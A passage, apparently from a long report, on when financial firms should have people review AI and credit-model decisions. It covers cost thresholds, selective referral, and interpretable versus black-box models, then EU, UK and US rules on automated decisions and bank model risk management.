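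Partial overlap in mistakes also raises the threshold. If it halves *q* from 0.4 to 0.2 in the $2,000 example, the threshold roughly doubles, to 14.8%, and would not fall below 9.1% however high the stakes.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which a person decides after seeing an AI's estimate. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. A person who correctly combined their own information with the AI's estimate could never do worse with the AI than without it. But people tend to treat agreement as independent confirmation. An underwriter who reads about a missed payment and then sees a credit score lowered by that payment may count it twice.

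With overlap below one half, the AI's estimate helps even a person who double-counts. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. The paper measures strength by precision, which is higher when estimates are closer to the truth. In one of its examples, where overlap is 0.67, the formulas show that the person does best alone if the AI is less than 0.68 times as precise as the person, and best with the AI's help if it is between 0.68 and about 1.10 times as precise. Above that, the AI does better alone.

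This theory predicts that human review will help most when the reviewer has evidence the model lacks. A loan officer who calls the applicant's employer has such evidence, but one who rereads the credit file behind the score has very little.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Because *p* differs from case to case, a firm can choose to review only some cases. For example, the lender might receive 10,000 applications. The model has a 2% chance of being wrong on each of 9,000 of them and a 20% chance on each of the other 1,000, which might come from self-employed people with irregular income. The costs and reviewers are the same as in the $2,000 example.

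| Policy | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Cost of reviews | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review all 10,000 | 152 | 192 | $250,000 | −$331,000 |
| Review the 1,000 uncertain cases | 80 | 16 | $25,000 | +$103,000 |

The model's average error rate is 3.8%, below the 7.7% threshold, so a lender that looked only at the average would review nobody and forgo the $103,000. Computer scientists call the policy in the last row selective prediction or deferral, and Yu and colleagues trace it to Chow's rule, an older rule for withholding a prediction when a model has low confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a similar policy from a fact-checking experiment, with the AI deciding cases where it is confident and people deciding the uncertain ones.

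Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers are scarce, the firm should start with the cases where review saves the most, so each additional reviewer saves less than the last. A slow review also delays the cases behind it. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) adds this delay to the cost of reviewing, so the threshold for review rises as the queue gets more congested.

Selective referral depends on the firm knowing *p* for each case. The model's confidence therefore needs to be calibrated, meaning that it is wrong on about 5% of the cases to which it assigns a 5% chance of error. Ranking cases well by their chance of error is not enough. Yu and colleagues tested this on forecasts of days when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. A more elaborate estimate of the forecasting model's errors ranked the days slightly better than plain confidence did, but it sent 44% of them to review instead of 31%.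 Its total cost was also higher, at 0.567 per day against 0.416, where one review costs 1.

Unfamiliar cases are harder still, because the model may be confidently wrong about them. Yu and colleagues added a safeguard that sends a human reviewer any case that differs too much from the training data. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the safeguard referred every case. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers were unlimited in number and never made mistakes. A lender entering a recession could likewise have many unfamiliar applications and too few underwriters to review them.

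### How authority changes the reviewer's effort

So far *q* has been a fixed property of the reviewer. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask how hard people will work when they have the final say and when an AI does.

In this theory, a firm chooses among projects whose value nobody knows at first. In lending, the projects could be loans. The firm gets *B* from the loan that suits it best and α*B* from the loan officer's favourite. The officer gets *b* from that favourite and β*b* from the firm's best loan. α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean that the two sides' interests are closer. The AI identifies the firm's best loan with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The officer learns which loans are good with probability *e*, which rises with effort, but the officer dislikes effort.

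If the AI has authority, the officer's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the return to extra effort is (1 − *E*)*b*. If the officer has authority, extra effort can also let the officer replace the AI's choice with their own favourite, and the return is (1 − *E*β)*b*. This return is at least as large, so the officer works at least as hard. The firm has to weigh any extra effort against the officer's tendency to choose loans that suit themselves.

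For example, suppose *E* and β are both 0.5, *b* is 1 and the cost of effort is *e*²/2. The officer then learns the loans' values half the time when the AI has authority and three-quarters of the time when the officer does.

| How good the officer's favourite is for the firm (α) | Firm's payoff if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.725*B* | 0.800*B* |
| 0.6 | 0.650*B* | 0.575*B* |

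The two arrangements are equally good at α = 0.75. The paper also gives a shortened condition for this cost function, under which the AI would be better in both rows, but it conflicts with the paper's own payoffs. The theory predicts that firms will leave decisions to people whose goals are close to the firm's and whose effort matters, even if the AI would choose better whenever both know the answer. It predicts that firms will automate decisions where interests diverge, as they might with a salesperson paid per loan.

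A better AI can make the firm worse off. If the officer decides and α is 0.9, raising *E* from zero to 0.5 lowers the firm's payoff from 0.9*B* to 0.8*B*, because the officer relies on the AI and works less. The example exaggerates the effect, since this officer would always find a good loan without any AI.

Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this. "Replacement AI" is good enough to make the decision itself, while "augmentation AI" helps a person who keeps the decision. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, suggests a system that ranks loan applications as an example of augmentation. "Unreliable AI" has authority to decide but fails often enough to keep staff alert, and "antagonistic AI" recommends options that staff dislike, so that they look for better ones. A bank would struggle to justify to its supervisor a credit model that it had deliberately made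 worse.

In the basic theory, the AI either finds the firm's best choice or returns nothing. Credit models, however, always return a number, and some of those numbers are badly wrong, so a lender has a further reason to keep its officers attentive. Agarwal and colleagues found that people reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which is some evidence for the behaviour the theory assumes.

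### Simple models or targeted explanations

The choice between interpretable and black-box models involves a different conflict, between a lender that wants to predict repayment and a regulator that may also care about gaps between ethnic groups or losses in a recession. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator that cannot follow a complex model but can see a simple summary of it, a regression of the model's predictions on a few variables.

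The regulator has two options. It can allow only models simple enough to read in full, which gives it complete control but loses accuracy. Or it can allow a complex model and dictate what the summary must look like, leaving the lender free to choose everything that the summary does not capture. When the two sides want different predictions for the same borrowers, the second option is better for the regulator under this condition:

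*error in summarising the disagreement* < *error in summarising the regulator's ideal model*

Each error is the average squared difference that remains after the best possible regression on the permitted variables. If the regulator objects only to how a lender treats home-equity loans, a few variables can describe the disagreement, even though predicting default well takes hundreds. Requiring a simple model would then reduce accuracy to resolve a narrow disagreement. Simple models are better when the disagreement is large and hard to describe with a few variables, or when they predict almost as well as complex ones.

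Most explanation tools, including those based on Shapley values, are designed to describe a model's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator does better with a targeted explanation, built from the variables that best capture the disagreement. For example, a regulator worried about ethnic gaps should look at the variables most closely related to ethnicity, which may not be the ones that drive most predictions.

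They tested this on about 300,000 American credit card accounts opened in 2012. The complex model used gradient boosting on 518 variables, and the simple models and the explanations used five. The approval gap in the table is the difference in approval rates between non-minority and minority borrowers when the lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
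|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The complex model with a targeted explanation was both fairer by this measure and more accurate than either simple model. In the test for recessions, the targeted approach beat the regulator's simple model in both good times and bad, but the lender's own simple model fitted better in good times, with an error of 0.104 against 0.125 for the targeted approach. A lender that gave good times 80% of the weight, as the paper assumes, would have preferred its own simple model.

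A linear regression on five variables is also a weak benchmark. Lenders can build scorecards with more characteristics and carefully chosen bands, and these may lose much less accuracy. And a targeted explanation works only if the regulator knows what to look for. A summary aimed at ethnic gaps could miss a strange rule that someone reading a scorecard might notice.

The same reasoning applies inside a firm, between the executives who are accountable for a model and the team that builds it. It predicts that firms will accept black-box models when they can name their main worries and test for them, and will otherwise insist on interpretable ones.

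### Costs that the review rule leaves out

Fines and damage to a firm's reputation can enter the rule in two ways. If they follow from a wrong decision, they simply raise *L*. But a regulator, a court or a newspaper may also treat a firm more harshly because nobody checked the decision. If having a reviewer reduces these expected penalties by *f* per case, review pays when:

*pqL* − (1 − *p*)*sL* + *f* > *c*

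A firm can then profit from a reviewer who changes nothing. Suppose an officer who rubber-stamps every recommendation costs $2 per case, but the officer's presence saves $3 per case in expected penalties. Both *q* and *s* are zero, yet the firm gains $1 per case. Penalties that depend on whether the review was real would remove this incentive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a theoretical study of such penalties, stresses that the EU's AI Act requires someone who can override the system, so a person's mere presence is not enough.

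The reviewer may also be blamed for the system's failures. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest to an opaque system become scapegoats when it fails. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who cannot in practice judge independently, and recommends minimum review budgets and a named person responsible for the whole system's safety. The threat of blame may make reviewers work harder if they have enough time and authority. Otherwise, it mostly encourages them to protect themselves, for instance by refusing every borderline applicant, which raises *s*.

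One fault can also affect thousands of customers at once. If each error costs $2,000, a model that makes independent errors on 1% of 1,000 loans has an expected loss of $20,000. A model with a 1% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong has the same expected loss, but it could cost the firm $2 million in a single day. Reviewing every case is an expensive way to find such a fault. A firm could instead check a sample regularly and stop the system if it finds a pattern of errors, which is closer to having a human on the loop.

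A firm may need to check a large sample of cases if errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that it would need about 2,995 independent checks with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Cases that share a template or a supplier are not independent, so the firm would often need more checks.

In fast trading, the cost *c* includes the profit lost while someone reviews the order. If *c* exceeds *qL*, the threshold is above 100%, and review would not be worth its cost even if the model were certain to be wrong. A trading firm in this position has to rely on preset limits and a kill switch.

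### What theory cannot settle

UK firms report using semi-autonomous systems that involve people in critical or ambiguous cases, as selective referral predicts. But a firm that cared only about blame might build the same system, because ambiguous cases are also the hardest to defend afterwards. To tell whether a firm wants better decisions or less blame, an outsider would need to know which of the model's errors the reviewers correct, which of its good decisions they make worse, and how much the firm expects to save in penalties.

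Lenders may not know these numbers. A lender can see the mistake when a loan the model approved goes unpaid, but when the model refuses someone who would have repaid and the reviewer agrees, there is no repayment record to reveal the error. The lender could measure mistaken refusals by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

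## Rules on automated decisions about borrowers and policyholders

Laws that protect borrowers and policyholders impose some of the penalties that a firm weighs when it decides whether to employ reviewers. Most of these laws don't mention any type of model, although firms' caution is often attributed to a legal ban on black-box models. They require reasons for a refusal, a way to contest it or a person with a real part in the decision, and these duties favour different designs.

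### The European ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is a ban in principle, which a firm can break even if no customer objects.

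Despite the ban, a firm may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a life insurer whose website sets premiums from a medical questionnaire would usually need explicit consent.

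Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The ban would cover an EU bank whose website refuses somebody a car loan within seconds, which is almost exactly an example in the GDPR's preamble. The bank could use an exception by asking applicants for consent and employing staff to hear complaints, or it could avoid the ban by having a loan officer decide each application. The ban applies regardless of the type of model, so it covers a ten-question scorecard that refuses people by itself but not a neural network that advises an officer with an independent view. Article 22 therefore gives firms a reason to involve people, but no direct reason to choose an interpretable model.

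### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

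That argument would have left OQ without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender, which had not calculated the score, could not have explained it. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

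SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The German court had serious doubts about the most obvious one, a national statute on credit scoring, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the ruling depends on the finding about how banks behaved. The ruling may not cover a bank that often lends to people with poor scores because its officers have seen better evidence. The CJEU did not say how often a bank must do this, and near-total agreement with the scores does not prove that officers ignore the files. A cautious bank would therefore give its officers evidence that the score does not contain, such as recent payslips, and record how they used it.

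The law is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself. The bank then has all the information, so no gap arises between two companies. But the CJEU also relied on the broad meaning of "decision", which could cover an in-house score that officers almost always follow.

### What a firm must explain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

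The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU did not adopt a court-appointed expert's list of what CK should receive, which comprised her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals behind those values.

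The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's existing debts had been €6,000 instead of €9,000. The bank can find this out for any model by changing the inputs and running the model again, so it can meet the duty even with a black box. Using an interpretable model does not automatically meet the duty, because a customer who received a scorecard's whole table of points might still not understand the decision.

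The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, explains that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. A lender therefore faces a legal risk if a supplier refuses to reveal its method.

Some accurate explanations are of little practical use. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old who is told that the bank would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant cannot become younger, though the information might support a discrimination claim. Advice to cancel some credit cards would be easier to act on.

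Górski goes further and argues that banks should give customers a justification instead of a technical explanation. The justification would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects them. Judges justify their rulings this way and aren't expected to describe what happened in their brains. But a bank could write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with why its model refused the loan. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" seems to exclude this, so the bank would also have to give a faithful account of the model's result.

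Before the Austrian ruling, some national courts accepted much less disclosure. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only the overall weights in its system. Overall weights can mislead, because income might carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides one person's case. The CJEU has since said that the right to an explanation covers the individual's result, so disclosing only overall weights is now unlikely to be enough.

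### A broader duty for consumer credit

A bank can avoid Article 22 by giving an officer a real part in the decision, but Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive still applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. EU countries were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

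A lender whose officers use a co-pilot system therefore has to explain the system's contribution as well as the officer's judgement, which gives it a reason to choose a model it can explain even when a person makes every decision. The directive also limits the assessment to relevant information about income, spending and other financial and economic circumstances. This discourages lenders from using social network data, even in an interpretable model.

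It remains unclear how much a lender must reveal about the "logic". Górski notes that the word could cover anything from a set of formulas to a statement that the lender used AI. The directive's wording is similar to the GDPR's, so the Austrian ruling is a reasonable guide.

Górski also reports research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. They valued interpretability mainly because it helped staff develop and improve the models, and much less for its use to customers. The same research found that legislation was among the main reasons for firms' internal rules on explanation. The law may therefore explain why a bank has a policy on explanations, but not fully explain why it chose a simple model.

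### The AI Act's postponed requirements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk and places extra duties on companies that build or use AI systems for these purposes. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Pricing car and home insurance is not on the list.

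Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve each loan, so a human on the loop could be enough. An interpretable model would make that person's work easier, but the Act does not require one.

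These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU regulation that postponed them came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services. When the European Commission proposed the delay, Euronews (2025) listed the assessment of loan applications among the affected uses. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential change in the package.

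The high-risk rules therefore cannot have required any lender to keep people in charge when firms answered the 2024 and 2026 surveys. Some firms may have prepared early because replacing a credit model takes time, but the delay also gives others a reason to wait.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, but only where other EU law does not provide one. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 could matter more in life and health insurance, which the directive does not cover. If an underwriter sets a premium after reading a model's recommendation, the decision may not be solely automated, and the customer might have to rely on Article 86.

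### A looser rule in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms no longer need to qualify for one of the old exceptions to fully automate most significant decisions. They may do so if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the outcome. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, so life insurers gain less freedom than lenders.

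The Act encourages firms to move human review from before the decision to after it. If a bank refuses 1,000 applicants and 30 object, it pays for 30 reviews instead of 1,000. But the 30 who object may not be the ones the model misjudged, since an applicant who assumes the bank is right will never find out about a mistake.

The change also gives firms less reason to pretend that a person decides. Under the Act, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so a bank whose officers are too rushed to review cases properly may find it easier to admit that its system decides and to run a good appeals process.

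The European Commission has also proposed loosening the EU's rules on automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' and consumers' interests in Brussels, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on such decisions and make them easier. The campaign network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that a draft compromise between member governments appeared to have dropped the change.

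### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they turn people down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Lenders must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse a higher credit limit. The duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

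Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application failed its internal standards. Companies with annual revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask.

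The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must give "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how the car's age relates to repayment. The interpretation permits several ways of selecting the reasons and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

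Keeping a person involved does not remove this duty and can add to it. Suppose a lender automatically refuses applicants who score below 600, provisionally accepts those who score above 650 and sends the rest to an officer. If an applicant scores 580, the reasons must come from the score. If an applicant scores 700 but an officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If an applicant scores 620 and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both. The system that refers uncertain cases to people is therefore the hardest of the three systems to document.

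Unlike Article 22, American law therefore gives lenders little reason to add a human reviewer, but it does give them good reason to use a model whose results they can break down accurately. A scorecard's results are easy to break down, while a gradient-boosting model needs a post-hoc method and some evidence that the method is accurate.

### The closest thing to a ban on black boxes

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that they did not understand their own technology. In a note, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

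This came closer to forbidding black boxes than anything in the European rules, but a lender could still use a model of any complexity if it could show that its explanations were accurate. The circular did not specify how accurate an approximation had to be, so a cautious lender might have avoided complex models because it did not know whether its evidence would satisfy the bureau.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with a later one on the proper use of sample refusal forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and explained how consumers' lawyers could still use the documents' interpretations in court.

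Despite the withdrawal, Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and its official interpretation still requires those reasons to describe the factors actually used. A lender that cannot identify those factors has the same legal problem as before. The withdrawal removed the bureau's clear statement that complexity is no excuse, and it probably reduced the risk that the bureau will pursue the point.

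### Unequal results without intent

American lenders have also had to consider whether their models produce unequal results. For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a practice that harmed a protected group without adequate justification could be unlawful even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. A model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still cause this kind of harm, known as disparate impact, for instance by relying on a characteristic that is much more common in one ethnic group.

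A person reading a scorecard may notice a suspicious characteristic but cannot tell from the points alone how approval rates differ between groups. To find out, the lender has to compare actual or simulated decisions, which it can do equally well for a black-box model. The effects test therefore encouraged firms to test their models' results more than it encouraged them to use simple models.

On 22 April 2026 the bureau issued a rule that removed the test. Under the new rule, as summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, but intentional discrimination remains unlawful. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Fair-housing groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, had sued in May to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it, so it remains in force while the case continues.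 The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027.

Federal law still gives mortgage lenders a reason to test for unequal results. The plaintiffs point out that the Supreme Court has interpreted a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, to allow disparate-impact claims (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer advocacy groups and other plaintiffs challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A*, 2026). A bank could have to justify an ethnic gap in its home loans under federal law but not a similar gap in its credit cards. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* adds that the change affects the consultants whom lenders hire to look for violations. If lenders buy fewer of these tests, they will know less about what their models do, even if those models are interpretable.

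### Rules for insurers

States make most insurance law in the United States. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it. Colorado, New York and California have more specific rules, and the table compares their effects.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the insurer must do | Design it favours |
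|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin, 2023 | AI that makes or supports decisions about consumers | Keep a written programme of controls in proportion to the possible harm | Any well-documented system |
| Colorado insurance law, 2021 | Models that use outside consumer data | Guard against unfair discrimination by race and other protected characteristics | Models whose results the insurer can test |
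| New York circular letter, 2024 | AI or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing | Test for unfair discrimination and give specific reasons for adverse decisions | Models with traceable reasons |
| California health insurance law, in force since 2025 | Decisions about whether care is medically necessary | Have a doctor or other qualified clinician make any decision to deny, delay or change care | A human in the loop for refusals |

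New York's regulator also told insurers that they cannot justify vague reasons by citing a supplier's trade secrets. An insurer that buys a pricing model must therefore get enough information from the supplier to explain the model's results. Under the NAIC bulletin, how strict the controls should be depends partly on how much humans are involved and how well outcomes can be explained, so an insurer can strengthen other controls where either is weak.

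California's rule comes closest to specifying how software and clinicians must divide the work. Software can approve a scan or an operation without a clinician, but it cannot refuse one. This makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. An insurer that counted only its own costs might instead let software refuse treatment and have clinicians review expensive approvals. Arizona also requires a medical director to review each such denial and use independent judgement rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

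The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, such as those used to price car insurance. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to match their safeguards, including explanations, human oversight, record-keeping and data checks, to the risk. An insurer could therefore use a less explainable model for a minor task, or use one under closer supervision.

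### How far the law favours simple models

A lender can lawfully use a black-box model under all of these regimes if it meets their other conditions. The FSB's reports of banks that approve credit cards with gradient boosting or neural networks are consistent with this reading, since those banks would have been taking a large legal risk if the law prohibited such models.

A lawful model can still be expensive to defend. A lender with a black box has to check that its post-hoc explanations are accurate and keep evidence for a court or regulator. If this work costs $300,000 and the black box would earn only $200,000 a year more than a scorecard, the lender will choose the scorecard. A large bank that expects to gain $20 million from the same improvement will choose the black box. The law can therefore lead small lenders to prefer interpretable models without banning black boxes.

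### The problem of token review

Critics can object that a rule like Article 22 encourages token human involvement. If human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, the easiest response for a bank is to have an officer accept every recommendation without reviewing it. The applicant would then be worse off than if the bank had openly automated the decision, because the bank could claim that the special rights to an explanation and to contest the decision no longer applied.

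Courts and legislators have largely anticipated token human review, and on paper it gives a bank no protection from the rules on automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling depends on how much the score actually influences the decision, and British law requires human involvement to be meaningful.

This is harder to enforce. A refused applicant does not know whether the officer opened the file, and the bank may have recorded only that the officer agreed. Going to court can also take years. CK won a final decision in Austria in October 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet still disputed what it had to tell her, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long. A bank that considers only the risk of individual lawsuits may decide that the risk is small enough to use a token reviewer.

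Regulators can reduce that temptation by inspecting firms without waiting for complaints. Legislators can remove it by making a duty apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. ECOA's duty to give reasons and the Consumer Credit Directive's duty to explain automated assessments both work this way. An American lender whose officer only clicks "reject" must send the applicant accurate reasons, just as it would if the refusal were fully automated.

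## Supervision of models and trading algorithms

Besides obeying the laws that protect customers, financial firms answer to prudential supervisors, who try to keep banks and insurers solvent, and to market supervisors, who try to keep trading orderly. Both rarely tell a firm which type of model to use. Bank supervisors expect more evidence for a model that people cannot interpret, so it costs more to run. Market supervisors mostly accept a trading firm's choice of model but limit the orders it can send.

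### How a bank checks a new model

A bank can lose money by relying on a wrong model or by using a good model for the wrong purpose. Model risk management is the set of procedures for preventing such losses. American supervisors described it in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which also became a reference for banks in other countries. The letter's replacement, SR 26-2, contains the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and keeps its main steps.

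Suppose a bank wants to replace its 12-question scorecard for car loans with a gradient-boosting model that uses 500 variables. It first enters the new model in an inventory, which should hold enough information for the bank to understand each model's risks. In the June 2026 draft of its sound practices, the FSB suggests recording the data sources, the main assumptions and limitations, the responsible staff and any other systems the model depends on. The scorecard's entry might fill a page. For the new model, staff have to trace 500 variables to their sources, some of which may be outside suppliers that can change their data without asking the bank.

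The bank then decides how closely to watch the model, usually by assigning it to a tier. Under the American guidance, materiality depends on the model's exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, and on its purpose. The scorecard and its replacement are used for the same loan decisions, so they are equally material. But the Federal Reserve also treats complexity as a source of inherent risk, so the new model could be assigned to a stricter tier even though the lending has not changed.

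Validation normally comes before a model's first use and includes checking whether the design makes sense. A validator can read all 12 rows of the scorecard in a morning and ask, for instance, why applicants lose points for staying longer in the same job. Nobody can review a model made of several hundred decision trees this way. The Federal Reserve accepts that measures of interpretability, or a comparison with other models, may be more practical in some cases. The validator might calculate Shapley values for a sample of applicants, check how the predicted risk changes as income rises, and build a simpler model to see where the two models disagree. A bank that adopts a black-box model may therefore have to pay for an interpretable one as well.

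Another part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what later happened. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the validator waits and counts the defaults. This takes about as much work for a black box as for an interpretable model. The more accurate model does better on this test, however hard it is to interpret, so this part of validation can favour a black box.

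The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts who have the knowledge and independence to criticise a model and enough standing to get it changed. An experienced lending manager can challenge a scorecard, but challenging a gradient-boosting model takes specialists who did not build it, and UK firms already report a shortage of skilled staff. A small bank may have only one employee who could do the work, probably the person who built the model.

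After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still works as customers and the economy change. If it tests every input once a month for a shift in the data, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the scorecard will produce one or two false alarms a year and the new model about 60. Staff must then investigate more than one a week, or make the test less sensitive and risk missing a real change.

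The same steps apply to models that a bank buys. Even if the supplier keeps its code, data or method secret, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and check its results.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

SR 26-2, issued on 17 April 2026, is less strict than this list of steps suggests. The three agencies that issued it expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but banks generally treated it almost as a rule.

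The guidance may still apply to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if its models are so numerous and complex that they expose it to significant risk. A $5 billion bank that relies on a few scorecards can probably ignore the guidance, but it may come within scope if it replaces them all with black boxes. It therefore has a reason to keep its models simple that a $500 billion bank, already above the threshold, does not have.

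The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. They excluded simple spreadsheet-style arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy because its founder thought this prudent is not using a model under this definition. A scorecard whose points come from a statistical analysis of past loans probably still counts.

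The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies said this was because these systems are new and changing quickly, and they left each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management. The guidance still covers other AI, such as gradient boosting. A bank therefore has detailed advice on validating a model that predicts car-loan defaults, but none from this document on validating a language model that drafts the case for a £5 million business loan.

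American model guidance therefore cannot explain why banks put people in charge of language models today. They may do so because they fear errors, are subject to other laws, or expect new guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

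### British managers who answer for models

In Britain the main text is the PRA's Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which was issued in 2023 and took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. Banks may consider how explainable a model is when they judge its complexity, so an opaque model can again end up in a stricter tier.

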